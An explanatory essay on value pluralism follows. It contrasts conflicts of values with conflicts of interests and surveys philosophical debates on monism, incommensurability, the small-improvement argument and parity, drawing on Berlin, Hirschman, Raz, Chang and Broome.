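# Value pluralism and conflicts of value that cannot be traded off

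## What is a conflict of values, and how does it differ from a conflict of interests?

A conflict of values arises when no available choice fully serves two things that people consider worth pursuing or protecting for their own sake, such as liberty and public order. Sociologists and students of negotiation usually contrast it with a conflict of interests, in which the parties want more of the same scarce thing, such as money, land or time. (The everyday "conflict of interest", an official's private stake in a public decision, is a different subject.) The difference matters in practice because the standard ways of ending a dispute, dividing the thing or compensating the loser, work well for conflicts of interests but often fail for conflicts of values.

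### The basic terms

A *value* is something a person or institution holds to be worth pursuing or protecting for its own sake. An *interest* is a stake in getting more of something that the parties can divide or that one party can compensate the other for. An *end* is what someone acts for, and a *means* is what they use to achieve it. Most people want money as a means, which is one reason quarrels over money tend to be quarrels over interests.

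In a *trade-off*, someone gives up some of one thing to get more of another. The rate of exchange is how much of the second thing makes up for a given loss of the first. A worker who will give up a free evening for 100 dollars but not for 50 has a rate somewhere in between. A conflict of values need not be a hard one, because people trade values too. Air passengers let strangers search their bags, giving up some privacy for more safety, and few of them think they have betrayed anything.

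The hardest value conflicts to resolve are *deep value conflicts*, in which people disagree about ends even when they agree on the facts, and at least one side refuses to trade its end off at any rate. The first condition excludes disputes that a good study would settle. The second requires only one side to refuse, because a trade needs both sides to agree.

### Disputes over facts, means and ends

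Suppose a city asks its police department both to keep order and to protect liberty. After a run of assaults in a park, the commander proposes to stop and search everyone who enters after dark, and three people object. A councillor doubts that the searches will reduce assaults. She and the commander disagree about facts, and a trial in one park might settle the dispute. A sergeant wants fewer assaults as much as the commander does but thinks street lamps and foot patrols would reduce them more, so they disagree about means. A civil liberties lawyer accepts the commander's forecast but says that even if assaults fall by a third, the police may not search people they have no reason to suspect.

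Only the lawyer's objection concerns ends, and even hers may be an ordinary trade-off. If she would drop her objection for a fall of two thirds, she has a rate of exchange, and the argument is about whether the searches meet it. If no reduction would change her mind, the conflict is deep. In practice, one person often holds all three objections, and people who object on principle tend to doubt the forecast as well, so better evidence can narrow such a dispute without ending it.

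Some writers use "value" far more widely. *Basic steps for dealing with problematic value pluralism*, a guide for research teams by Laursen, Crowley and Gonnerman, counts as a value any desire, conscious or not, that directs a person's actions, including whims about how to name files. When a reader asked whether any disagreement would then not come from values, Crowley replied that two people can share values while one of them is wrong about which plan serves those values. He was also inclined to treat interests as a subset of values, though he was not wholly convinced. The wide definition suits a team that wants to bring every source of friction into the open. But it puts a preference about file names in the same class as an objection to unjustified searches, so it cannot help predict which disputes an offer will settle.

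### Aubert's and Hirschman's distinctions

The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert drew an early and much simpler version of the contrast. In *Competition and dissensus*, Aubert (1963) separated competition, where the parties want the same scarce good, from dissensus, where they disagree about values or facts. Competitors may agree on everything that matters, including how desirable the good is, and people can be in dissensus without competing for anything scarce. Aubert's dissensus is wider than deep value conflict because it includes factual disagreements, such as the councillor's doubts about whether searches work.

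Thirty years later the economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar distinction from a different starting point. Hirschman (1995), in *Conflitos sociais como pilares da sociedade de mercado democrática*, the Portuguese translation of a 1994 essay, asked when conflict holds a society together and when it tears one apart. The French theorist Marcel Gauchet and the German sociologist Helmut Dubiel had argued that democracies are held together by the experience of working through conflicts and do not need a prior consensus on the good life. Hirschman thought this was right for some conflicts and wanted to know which.

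Hirschman argued that market democracies mostly produce "more-or-less" conflicts, over how to share the social product among classes, industries and regions. These conflicts come up constantly and take many forms. The parties can compromise because what is at stake can be divided, and they all understand that the deal is temporary. "Either-or" conflicts, which Hirschman associated with societies split by ethnic, linguistic or religious rivalry, don't allow this kind of compromise. He thought they were also becoming more common in the older democracies, above all in the United States, and gave abortion and multiculturalism as examples. Societies have ended either-or conflicts by eliminating one of the groups, or by agreeing to live and let live. These outcomes are horribly different, but both give people the often false impression that they have solved the problem for good.

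Hirschman found it ironic that Marxism had presented class struggle as the most irreconcilable conflict of modern society, when it was in fact the one best suited to bargaining. He attributed the error to nineteenth-century observers' memory of the wars of religion. They took the quarrel between capital and labour for another conflict of the same kind, which made radical cures look necessary. By the 1990s he feared that people with decades of practice in bargaining were making the opposite mistake. They could no longer believe that anyone felt that strongly about an issue, and he thought this had led them to underestimate the hatreds in Yugoslavia.

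The two distinctions differ somewhat from each other and from the distinction between conflicts of interest and deep conflicts of value. Hirschman's depends on whether the parties can divide the thing at stake. Two sisters who inherit a painting cannot divide it, but one can buy the other out, and their dispute need not involve values. Searches in a park are divisible, since the police could search half as many people, but the lawyer would still refuse. Her conflict is deep because she will not take anything in exchange.

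### Why bargaining suits interests and fails with ends

A wage dispute shows what makes bargaining possible. Suppose the union would rather strike than accept a rise below 4 per cent, and the employer would rather face a strike than pay more than 7. Any figure between 4 and 7 leaves both better off than a strike, and they only have to settle which one. If the union instead insisted on 7 and the employer stopped at 4, no wage would satisfy both, but the employer could add holidays or job guarantees until the union accepted a lower figure. The contract also runs out in a year or two, so whichever side did badly can bargain again.

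The peace researcher Johan Galtung's definition of conflict, as actors in pursuit of incompatible goals, allows a more exact statement. Galtung, in *Theories of Conflict*, takes the range of outcomes that would satisfy the parties, which he calls the acceptability region (ACC), and the range in which their goals cannot be realised together, the incompatibility region (INC). A conflict exists when the first lies inside the second:

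ACC ⊂ INC

No feasible outcome would satisfy the parties. In bargaining over interests, each added inducement makes more outcomes acceptable, until one of them is also feasible.

This mechanism does not work in the park. The commander could offer to search every second visitor. That would halve the number of searches, but the lawyer would still think each remaining one wrongs somebody, and the commander would lose part of the deterrent he wanted. He could offer to pay for a legal aid clinic, but she may well see that as an attempt to buy her. She also cannot treat a concession as temporary, as the union can, because agreeing once would show that she was willing to trade the principle away. Her acceptability region therefore does not change. The list of feasible outcomes still can. If somebody finds a way to make the park safe without the searches, the conflict ends without either side making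 a concession.

According to Mamo (2025), in *Three Ways of Looking at Dispute Resolution*, interest-based negotiation is central to contemporary dispute resolution theory, and its critics have long complained that it plays down legal rights and weakens group solidarity. Mamo also describes a rights-based strand centred on the state and a communitarian strand centred on relationships. The lawyer would recognise the critics' complaint, because a mediator who asks what interest lies behind her objection assumes that there is one.

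How much people care about something is separate from whether they would refuse to exchange it, so intensity alone doesn't distinguish values from interests. *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate*, an essay on the political science site The Loop, comes close to distinguishing them that way. It claims that a person has low stakes in a disagreement when the reasons are mere interests without a deeper connection to the sense of self, and that the parties should explain their stakes to each other and then make concessions in proportion. But a tenant facing eviction has a pure interest in the rent and enormous stakes, and she would gladly take the money. A rule of proportional concessions also presupposes that each side can concede something, which one side in a deep value conflict denies.

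### Where the distinction blurs

Most real disputes involve both interests and values. For example, two families may claim the same field, one because it wants the land for grazing and the other because its dead are buried there. The grazing has a market price, but the family that tends the graves sees them as having no price. They might still agree to fence off the graves and settle the rest with a payment, which would show that their conflict over most of the field was one of interests. But if the second family holds that the whole field is sacred, it will refuse that offer.

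Hirschman himself conceded that either-or conflicts usually have negotiable components, and that conflicts that look like more-or-less always have some indivisible component or source. Strikers in Latin America, for example, had repeatedly told observers that they were fighting for higher wages but above all for respect, which they felt the upper classes denied them on ethnic or racial grounds. An employer who offered such strikers only money would leave their main demand unmet.

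Values and interests also affect each other in a dispute. In *Conflict of Interest and Value Dissensus*, first published in 1973, Druckman defined a conflict of interest as a difference in preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource, and proposed that it becomes more intense when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values. Loyalties that cut across the two camps make it less intense. In a later introduction, Druckman noted that experiments support the intensifying effect. Changing the framing can at least partly reverse it. *Mediating value conflicts* describes work by Kouzakova and colleagues (2012) in which people felt less personally involved and saw more common ground when an objectively similar disagreement was presented with more emphasis on interests and less on values. This is encouraging for mediators, though people who see common ground may still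 be unwilling to give up their ends.

A sceptic will say that talk of values is often cover for interests. Homeowners who oppose a hostel to protect "the character of the neighbourhood" may be thinking of house prices. One can test this by offering to compensate them for any loss in price and seeing whether they still object, or by looking at whether they defend the neighbourhood's character when doing so costs them money. Neither test is conclusive. Homeowners may refuse compensation as a bluff to raise the offer, or accept it because they are too poor to turn it down. People can also present a conflict of values as one of interests, as the strikers did when they expressed a demand for respect as a wage claim. People's words are therefore weak evidence of which kind of conflict they are in, and their response to a serious offer is better evidence.

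An either-or dispute can sometimes be divided into smaller questions, some of them open to bargaining. Hirschman hoped that people trained in negotiation would find such questions even in conflicts that seemed irreconcilable. In the park dispute, they are the hours of the searches, how long the police keep records, who hears complaints, and how much suspicion an officer needs. The commander and the lawyer could settle most of these quickly. They would still have to decide whether an officer may search someone with no grounds at all. This is the deep value conflict, and it may be much smaller than the original dispute.

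Hirschman called his own categories a first approximation. He suspected that "either-or" was a convenient label for a long list of new and unfamiliar problems, some far more manageable than others, which a society could come to understand only by living through them. He was thinking of Soviet theorists of the 1950s, who said that capitalism suffered from "antagonistic" contradictions that would destroy it, while their own societies had only harmless "non-antagonistic" ones. The capitalist societies outlived the Soviet ones. His caution is a reason not to declare in advance that a dispute cannot be settled, but it does not weaken the narrower claim that an offer will fail where one side accepts no rate of exchange.

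### Within one person, between people, inside an organisation

A conflict of values can also arise within one person. An officer on duty in the park may care both about the people who get assaulted there and about the teenagers she would have to search, and so feel both sides of the dispute between the commander and the lawyer. There is no other party to compensate her. McPherson, writing on the economist Thomas Schelling, remarks that in standard economic theory, conflicts within a person could count only as failures of rationality. Schelling treated them as a basic and lasting part of life that people had better learn to live with. A drinker at odds with himself over the next glass, the kind of case McPherson has in view, is perhaps closer to weakness of will than to a clash of values. The officer is not weak-willed, since she would endorse both of her ends on reflection and would think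 less of a colleague who had only one.

People who share all their values can still disagree over them. In an example from Laursen and colleagues, two researchers are both committed to transparency and accountability, but publishing their work open access costs much more than the budget they gave their funder. One feels bound by accountability to keep to the budget, and the other feels bound by transparency to pay the fee.

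Organisations can build such a conflict into their structure. Thacher (2001), in *Conflicting Values in Community Policing*, argues that different organisations advance different social values and come into conflict when they try to work as partners. In his view, police reformers who had put great faith in partnerships between police and neighbourhood groups had overlooked this obstacle. He also thought the conflict did some good, because it forced police to attend to neglected parts of their mandate. The same conflict can arise within a single police department if it judges its patrol commanders by the crime figures and its legal office by the number of complaints upheld. Each side then argues for one of the two ends that the city gave the department, and the chief who has to choose between their recommendations is in the same position as the officer in the park. Philosophers dispute whether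 values are plural at all. If they are not, the chief and the officer do not face two separate ends, and have only failed to work out which course does more for a single underlying good.

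## Are there many basic values or only one?

*Value monists* hold that every value is a form of, or a means to, a single basic value, usually pleasure or well-being. *Value pluralists* hold that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to a deeper one. For a monist, the police chief choosing between order and liberty has to calculate which option yields more of the single basic value, though he may find this hard to do.

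Monists and pluralists agree that many different things are good, but they disagree about what makes them good. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, uses that question to distinguish the theories. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only basic good, would say that sipping a coffee and finishing a proof in logic are both good because they are pleasant. Someone who thinks knowledge is also good in itself has a second reason to call the proof good, which makes her a pluralist.

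Some theories are monist in name only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that "well-being" may be a single word for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A utilitarian who uses the word that way has several basic values.

### Berlin's pluralism

The best-known statement of pluralism is *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969), Isaiah Berlin's 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Berlin attacked the old belief that all the things people rightly value must ultimately be compatible. He argued that ordinary experience does not support this belief. Social justice leaves room for only a modest amount of individual liberty, justice conflicts with generosity, and public loyalties conflict with private ones. If human ends are many and not all compatible, better knowledge and institutions will never wholly remove the need to sacrifice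 some of them.

Berlin wanted people to be honest about what they sacrifice. A man who gives up some of his freedom so that others will be less poor may be doing the right thing, but he has still lost freedom. Berlin thought it was confused to say that the man had gained "social" freedom instead, because "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice or culture". He still thought a society must weigh liberty against equality, happiness, security and public order, and he approved of compelling children to go to school. He need not have objected to a chief who allowed some searches in the park, but he would have objected if the chief had told the people searched that they had lost no liberty.

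According to the political theorist George Crowder, Berlin's central claim is that no single formula correctly settles every conflict between values. A monist can accept that values conflict but still believe that there is such a formula. Berlin thought that grading all values on one scale would reduce moral decisions to calculations a slide rule could do.

Readers have found parts of Isaiah Berlin's lecture ambiguous or inconsistent, according to *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page introducing it. Berlin's case for pluralism mixes claims of different strength. Experience of conflict can support the modest conclusion that we have no reason to expect harmony among values. But Berlin also called it a necessary truth that we cannot have everything, and no number of past conflicts could establish that. He also blamed the belief in a final harmony for the slaughter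 of individuals in the name of great ideals, since people who are sure that a perfect society is within reach will think almost any sacrifice worth making. He may have been right about the history, but that would not show that the belief is false. And a utilitarian who distrusts her own forecasts has a reason not to kill people for the sake of a distant future, without giving up monism.

### Pluralism, relativism and disagreement

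Berlin's critics sometimes took him for a relativist, a label he rejected in a later passage reproduced in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007). He described relativists as treating a preference for kindness over concentration camps like a preference for milk in one's coffee. Berlin thought that the values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human are finite in number, perhaps 26, 74 or 122. Weinstock draws the same line in *Moral pluralism* (1998), where pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can consistently believe that the basic values are as objective as arithmetic.

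Disagreement does not prove pluralism either. Two strict utilitarians share their only basic value, but they will still argue over the park searches if they expect different results. People may also disagree because the evidence is hard to weigh. The philosopher John Rawls explained reasonable disagreement partly in this way, without claiming that pluralism is true.

### The experience of conflict

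The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire appealed to the everyday experience of facing conflicting moral requirements at every stage of life. Choosing between a sick parent and a demanding job doesn't feel like comparing two quantities of one thing. If we should take such experience at face value until we have a reason not to, pluralism is the natural starting point. Psychological research by Gill and Nichols, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the claim that people experience values as plural, though it cannot show that their experience is accurate.

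Utilitarians explain that experience by treating the many values as means to well-being. Painting a picture produces beauty, reading a book produces knowledge, and both beauty and knowledge make lives go better. Liberty and order would also be means to well-being. People live better when the police leave them alone and when nobody assaults them, but a city with limited resources cannot have the most of both. On this account, conflicts are as common as Hampshire said, but they are conflicts between means to well-being.

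Pluralists reply that some goods seem to outrank others whatever the amounts. John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures could outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure. If the two were the same kind of good, enough doughnuts should eventually make up for the loss of all conversation. Monists answer that the tenth doughnut adds less than the first, and perhaps the pleasures of eating as a whole add less and less, so that their total never equals the value of conversation. James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, objected that he might want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even if the second never lost its appeal.

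A secret search is a harder case for the hedonist. Suppose the police could scan everyone in the park without anybody finding out. The visitors would feel no distress, yet the civil liberties lawyer would still say that the police had wronged them. A monist can accommodate her view by changing the basic value from pleasure to the satisfaction of desires, since the visitors want the police not to search them and the scan frustrates that desire even if they never know. But people also desire things that are bad for them, or want something only because of a mistake. If the monist therefore counts only well-informed desires, the features of the things desired seem to partly determine what is valuable, and there are many such features. Griffin saw this danger and accepted that his desire-based account was compatible with a strong pluralism.

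### Regret and the moral remainder

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker offered a more exact argument, which starts from the claim that a person can choose correctly and still reasonably regret the option she rejected. If the two options had differed only in the amount of a single value, the better one would have contained everything the worse one did and more, leaving her nothing to regret. Some choices must therefore involve more than one value. The value that the better option does not make up for is called the *moral remainder*.

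In Stocker's example, someone can spend the day lying on a beach or discussing philosophy. Suppose the beach is the better choice because lying there would be very pleasant and the discussion would add little to her understanding. She may still feel she has missed something the beach did not offer. Heathwood contrasts this with choosing a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, where it would make no sense to regret missing the medium one.

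Thomas Hurka objected to this argument on the grounds that a choice involving only one value can also leave regret. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben. You rightly choose Ben, but you may reasonably regret that Ann gets nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elinor Mason answers that this is not *moral* regret. For a monist of this kind, pleasure matters, but "pleasure for Ann" has no separate weight, so you may feel sorry for her even though there is no moral loss. Mason allows that Hurka may still have explained why people feel regret, if they tend to confuse moral and non-moral regret.

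The argument looks weaker still if both options offer only pleasure. When Heathwood compares the pleasures of the beach with those of philosophical talk, regret seems about as reasonable as before, although a hedonist recognises only one basic value on either side. Regret fades as the two pleasures become more alike, and it disappears in the milkshake case. It seems to depend on having missed a different kind of good thing, and a monist can admit different kinds of pleasure. Some monists deny that one can reasonably regret the rejected option, and say that people only regret not being able to have both. Heathwood objects that we would then expect people to feel the same way about the medium milkshake, and they don't.

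Regret is therefore poor evidence about the number of basic values. What people think they owe one another afterwards may be stronger evidence for Williams and Stocker. An officer who searches an innocent teenager, with good reason, may feel that she owes him an apology and an explanation, and feeling sorry for him does not fully explain why. A utilitarian will say that apologies are a useful habit, but whether usefulness is the only reason to apologise is part of the original dispute about whether there is more than one basic value.

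### Ross's several duties

Like Stocker, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross trusted considered moral judgement, but he applied it to duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he argued that there are several *prima facie* duties, which bind us unless they conflict with a weightier one. They include keeping promises, making up for harm we have done, showing gratitude, helping others and not injuring them. A woman who misses an appointment because she stops to help at a road accident has done right. Her promise to be there still counted, but her duty to help outweighed it. Ross thought that no single feature explained all these duties.

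W. D. Ross argued for several basic goods by comparing imaginary states of the universe. If two states contain equal pleasure, but one is full of virtuous people and is better than the other, which is full of vicious people, then pleasure cannot be the only good. If two states contain equal virtue, but one is full of intense pleasure and is better than the other, which is full of intense pain, then virtue cannot be the only good either.

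Monists can try to explain these judgements away. Virtue and promise-keeping nearly always make lives go better, so people may have come to see these reliable means as ends in themselves. People asked to suppose that the vicious universe is just as pleasant may also be unable to keep that assumption in mind. This is plausible, but Heathwood warns that such explanations can undermine every intuition about value, including the intuition that pleasure is good.

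Monists also object that Ross's lists look arbitrary. If there is no reason why these items are on the list and others are not, the theory leaves something unexplained. If there is a reason, it seems to identify the one feature that makes them all good, which would make the theory monist. But pluralists can ask why pleasure should be the only item on the hedonist's list, and hedonists have no obviously better answer. The philosopher Patricia Marino adds that an explanation with fewer principles is not better if there really are many values. Simplicity therefore gives monism at most a small advantage. Ross's comparisons seem to me the best argument for pluralism because they do not depend on how a choice feels.

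### Dworkin's unity of value

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin challenged pluralism in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He treated liberty, equality and other values as distinct and derived none of them from a deeper one, although his claim that value is "one big thing" sounds monist. But he denied that these values conflict. He argued that when two values seem to clash, we have misunderstood at least one of them and should look for an interpretation that removes the clash and is also convincing in its own right.

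Taxation is Dworkin's standard example. Many people think that a tax to pay for health care reduces liberty for the sake of equality. Dworkin interpreted liberty as the freedom to do what you like so long as you respect the moral rights of others. On this interpretation, if the sick have a right to basic care, a tax that pays for it takes away no liberty.

Critics have tested Dworkin's view with an imaginary epidemic. A state owes all its citizens basic care, but the only doctors who can treat the disease suffer from severe seasonal depression and will not work in winter at any wage. The state can leave the winter patients untreated, which is unequal, or force the doctors to work, which no plausible account of liberty allows. Dworkin could reinterpret equality so that it requires only the care a state can provide without violating anyone's rights. But he has already defined liberty in terms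 of the rights that equality creates, so each definition would depend on the other.

That circle may not trouble someone who thinks values support one another. Stretching the concepts is a more serious problem. A man in prison under a just law is unfree, and an interpretation on which he has lost no liberty leaves out part of what people cared about. Dworkin answered that bare facts do not fix the content of values. But people's convictions still limit how values can be interpreted, as his own demand for a convincing interpretation implies. A defender can always say that a better interpretation that no one has found yet would remove the conflict, but then no case could count against the theory. Reinterpretation is still worth trying first, because some conflicts do rest on a crude idea of liberty or order. Williams thought that when it fails, telling the losers they have lost nothing is likely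 to make them angrier.

### Why plural values may still be comparable

People may be able to compare values even if pluralism is true. Two values are *incommensurable* if they have no common unit of measurement, and two options are *incomparable* if no comparison such as "better" or "equally good" holds between them. A council may have no common unit for liberty and order but still know that searching every home each night to prevent a few bicycle thefts would be wrong. Williams called the assumption that comparison requires a common unit baseless, and noted that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without converting both into a third thing.

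Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, defended pluralism against Crowder, who had argued that pluralists must leave choices between basic values undetermined by reason. They thought he had confused two claims. They considered it obviously true that reason does not require any one value to win every conflict, but obviously false that reason cannot help decide which value should win in a particular case. For example, justice should often prevail over loyalty, but sometimes loyalty matters more, and reasonable people can discuss which should prevail in a given case.

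Incomparability might arise with only one basic value. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 times, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Both are pleasures, so a hedonist could also have trouble comparing them. Pluralism therefore only removes one argument that the lawyer must be wrong to refuse every rate of exchange, namely that liberty and order are amounts of the same thing, and does not show that she is right.

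### Does pluralism support liberalism?

Berlin believed that pluralism gave people a reason to value the freedom to choose. If all good things were compatible, people would not need to choose between them, and freedom of choice would matter much less. In an interview with Elisabetta Ambrosi (2007), in *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, Crowder said that pluralism is difficult to combine with liberalism because liberals generally rank individual liberty and toleration above other values, while pluralists seem committed to denying any such general ranking.

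John Gray, who wrote a study of Berlin's thought, concluded that liberalism is only one of many legitimate ways of life. On his view, a society that puts solidarity or tradition before personal choice is not necessarily mistaken. Crowder also doubted at first that pluralism favours liberalism, but came to think that it does. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, he accepts community as a real value but argues that pluralists should be ready to question traditions. He also argues that pluralism supports personal autonomy, because people who must choose between basic values without a formula need to be able to judge for themselves. William Galston, a political theorist who had advised President Clinton, also defended a liberal state on pluralist grounds, but put more emphasis on leaving room for different ways of life, including those of groups that do not prize autonomy.

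Gray's objection succeeds against anyone who argues that liberty always comes first because no value always comes first. But Berlin and Williams needed only to make a stronger case for freedom than its opponents could make for competing values, and they thought such a case had to draw on social and historical reality. Their defence is harder to refute in the abstract, but it does not guarantee that liberty will take priority everywhere.

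Scholars of public administration have had a similar argument about whether pluralism is useful to officials. The philosopher Robert Talisse and the administration scholars Overeem and Verhoef objected that pluralism gives administrators no guidance, because it is a thesis about the nature of values, not a method for making decisions. Gjalt de Graaf, who studies how officials cope with conflicting values, defended it as a useful way to describe and investigate the dilemmas they face. The two positions are compatible. A police chief who becomes a pluralist still does not know how many searches to allow, but he has a reason to study how other departments have dealt with the same conflict instead of waiting for a formula to settle it.

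## Why might two values have no rate of exchange?

No fall in assaults would persuade the civil liberties lawyer to accept searches of people the police do not suspect. Three beliefs could explain her refusal. She may believe that liberty and order have no common unit, so nobody can calculate how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. She may believe that neither policy is better, yet the two are not equally good. Or she may believe that agreeing to the exchange would destroy what she is protecting, however good the terms.

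Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for all three ideas and for several others. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six senses and recommends reserving the word for the lack of a common unit of measurement. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in their revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, apply it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

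### Ranking without a common unit

Nobody can say that a fair tax is 20 units more valuable than a slice of blueberry pie, or three times as valuable. But as Bernard Williams pointed out, a ranking does not need such a unit. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), expect almost everyone to agree without hesitation that a hospital should treat a gunshot wound before a sprained ankle. The word "incommensurable" comes from the Greek mathematicians' discovery that no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, even though anyone can see that the diagonal is longer.

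To rank options, we need a respect in which to compare them, which Chang calls a *covering consideration*. One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but it can't simply be greater. Two careers may be impossible to rank for happiness even though one clearly pays more. The lawyer and the commander could agree about which plan does more for order and which does more for liberty, and still disagree about which is better policing.

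Henry Richardson distinguished two claims of commensurability, as an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains. *Strong commensurability* is the claim that one common value provides a true ranking of the options in every conflict. *Weak commensurability* is the claim that in each conflict some value provides a true ranking, though not necessarily the same one each time. A police chief might rank plans for the park by how far residents would trust his officers afterwards, and rank plans for a demonstration by how well they protect political speech. He would be relying on weak commensurability and could consistently reject the strong kind.

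If no single unit measures every value, a cost-benefit analysis in dollars cannot accurately measure all of a policy's gains and losses. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but Chang finds a hint in his work that an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes. On that basis, a city could adopt a dollar figure for each assault, though the lawyer could reasonably ask who would choose it.

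### Exchanges that would destroy the good

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to put a price on some goods is part of having them. He used the example of a stranger who offers you a large sum of money to leave your husband or wife for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributed the indignation people feel at such an offer partly to what the exchange would symbolise. In his view, someone who thinks such companionship has a price may live well in other ways but is not capable of it. Philosophers often make the same point about friendship, arguing that anyone willing to drop a friend for enough money was never much of a friend.

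Raz thought that people who believe companionship and money cannot be compared are able to have a certain kind of relationship, and that people who don't believe this have chosen a different sort of life. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason, which he did not believe.

Ruth Chang raised two objections to Raz's account. First, it makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in, which seems a weak basis for a claim about value. Second, it fails to explain why people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to save one, since incomparability runs equally in both directions. Chang concludes that these people rank friendship far above money, at least up to some very large sum, and she calls this "emphatic comparability".

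The asymmetry is a good reason to doubt that friendship and money have no ranking, but it does not show that the sale would be harmless. A judge may be sure that donating a bribe to a hospital would do more good than a correct verdict in a minor case. She has ranked the two outcomes but still cannot sell the verdict, because a decision made for money is no longer a judgement on the evidence. This ban covers only certain transactions, however. A man who takes a job abroad for the salary also gives up months with his wife, but few people would say he had sold his time with her. The lawyer can therefore refuse the commander's offer to fund a legal aid clinic on the grounds that it is an attempt to buy her. The city still has to decide how much liberty to give up for order when nobody is buying anything.

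Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argued that some comparisons have no point. If a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she will normally ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and she has no use for a ranking of their overall value. Anderson held that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. Chang replied that people sometimes need comparisons that Anderson thought pointless. For example, a museum director with one free wall might have to choose between two paintings.

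### The small-improvement argument

Raz also described a choice in which taking money would not be shameful. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her. To test whether they are equally good, we can add 1,000 dollars a year to the lawyer's salary. She would rather be a lawyer with the extra money than without it, but the money does not make the law better than music. If the two careers had been equally good, even the smallest improvement to one would have made it better than the other.

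Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*. L stands for the legal career, M for the musical career, and L⁺ for the legal career with $1,000 more a year.

1. L is not better than M, and M is not better than L.
2. L⁺ is better than L.
3. L⁺ is not better than M.
4. Therefore L is neither better than M, nor worse, nor equally good.

Statements 2 and 3 imply that L and M are not equally good. If they were, anything better than L would also be better than M. L⁺ is better than L, so it would be better than M, which contradicts statement 3. The added sum can be any amount that improves the legal career without settling the choice, such as 5,000 dollars if 1,000 means nothing to her.

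The argument rests on four assumptions. The first, which few people dispute, is that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The second is that every comparison concerns the same respect, because the argument fails if statement 1 is about fulfilment and statement 2 only about income. The third is that statements 1 and 3 are true, not just that the woman cannot tell which career is better. The fourth, needed only to conclude that the careers are incomparable, is that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. The four main readings of the case differ over the last two assumptions.

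### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepted them all. He took incomparability to mean that neither career is better and that they are not equally good.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued that two options can be comparable even when none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them. She asked whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Now imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone who has almost no talent. Mozart was clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thought that such a small difference in talent could not make one sculptor comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so every sculptor in the line,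 including Michelangelo, must be comparable with him. If neither man was more creative and they were not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which she called being *on a par*.

This *chaining argument* is the most direct objection to Raz's reading, but it resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a pile that is not a heap into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning has the same fault because "is comparable with" is vague, so a long series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. Chang had seen this danger and argued that the expression is not vague, but Elson replies that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

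If Elson is right, Chang loses her main argument for parity, but parity may still exist. People say that two very different artists are in the same league, which implies more than a failure to compare them. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, had similarly suggested that a poet and a novelist competing for a prize might be only imprecisely equal. He thought a slightly better poet would not necessarily beat the novelist, even if the judges knew all the facts.

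### Vagueness and ignorance

The British philosopher John Broome thinks that defenders of the small-improvement argument mistake vagueness for a gap in value. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. We could make "bald" precise by choosing a maximum number of hairs, and a borderline man would count as bald under some choices but not others. In the same way, we could make "better career" precise in many ways, each giving a definite weight to income, artistic achievement and service to others. The law is better under some of these and music under others, so it is neither true nor false that the law is better. This conflicts with statement 1 of the argument, according to which it is false.

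Broome originally supported this view with a *collapsing principle*: if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He has since accepted a counterexample from Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries and likes all large countries equally and all other countries equally. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might count as better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. That could be true only if France were definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

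In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome gives a different argument for vagueness. As a legal career improves and comes closer to being better than a musical one, the case for choosing it should gradually grow stronger. Vagueness explains this, because the improving legal career is better than the musical one on more and more ways of making "better career" precise. If it were false that either career is better, a legal career and a improved version of it would have the same standing against the musical one. Broome admits that this argument is not conclusive, since the gradual change might have another source.

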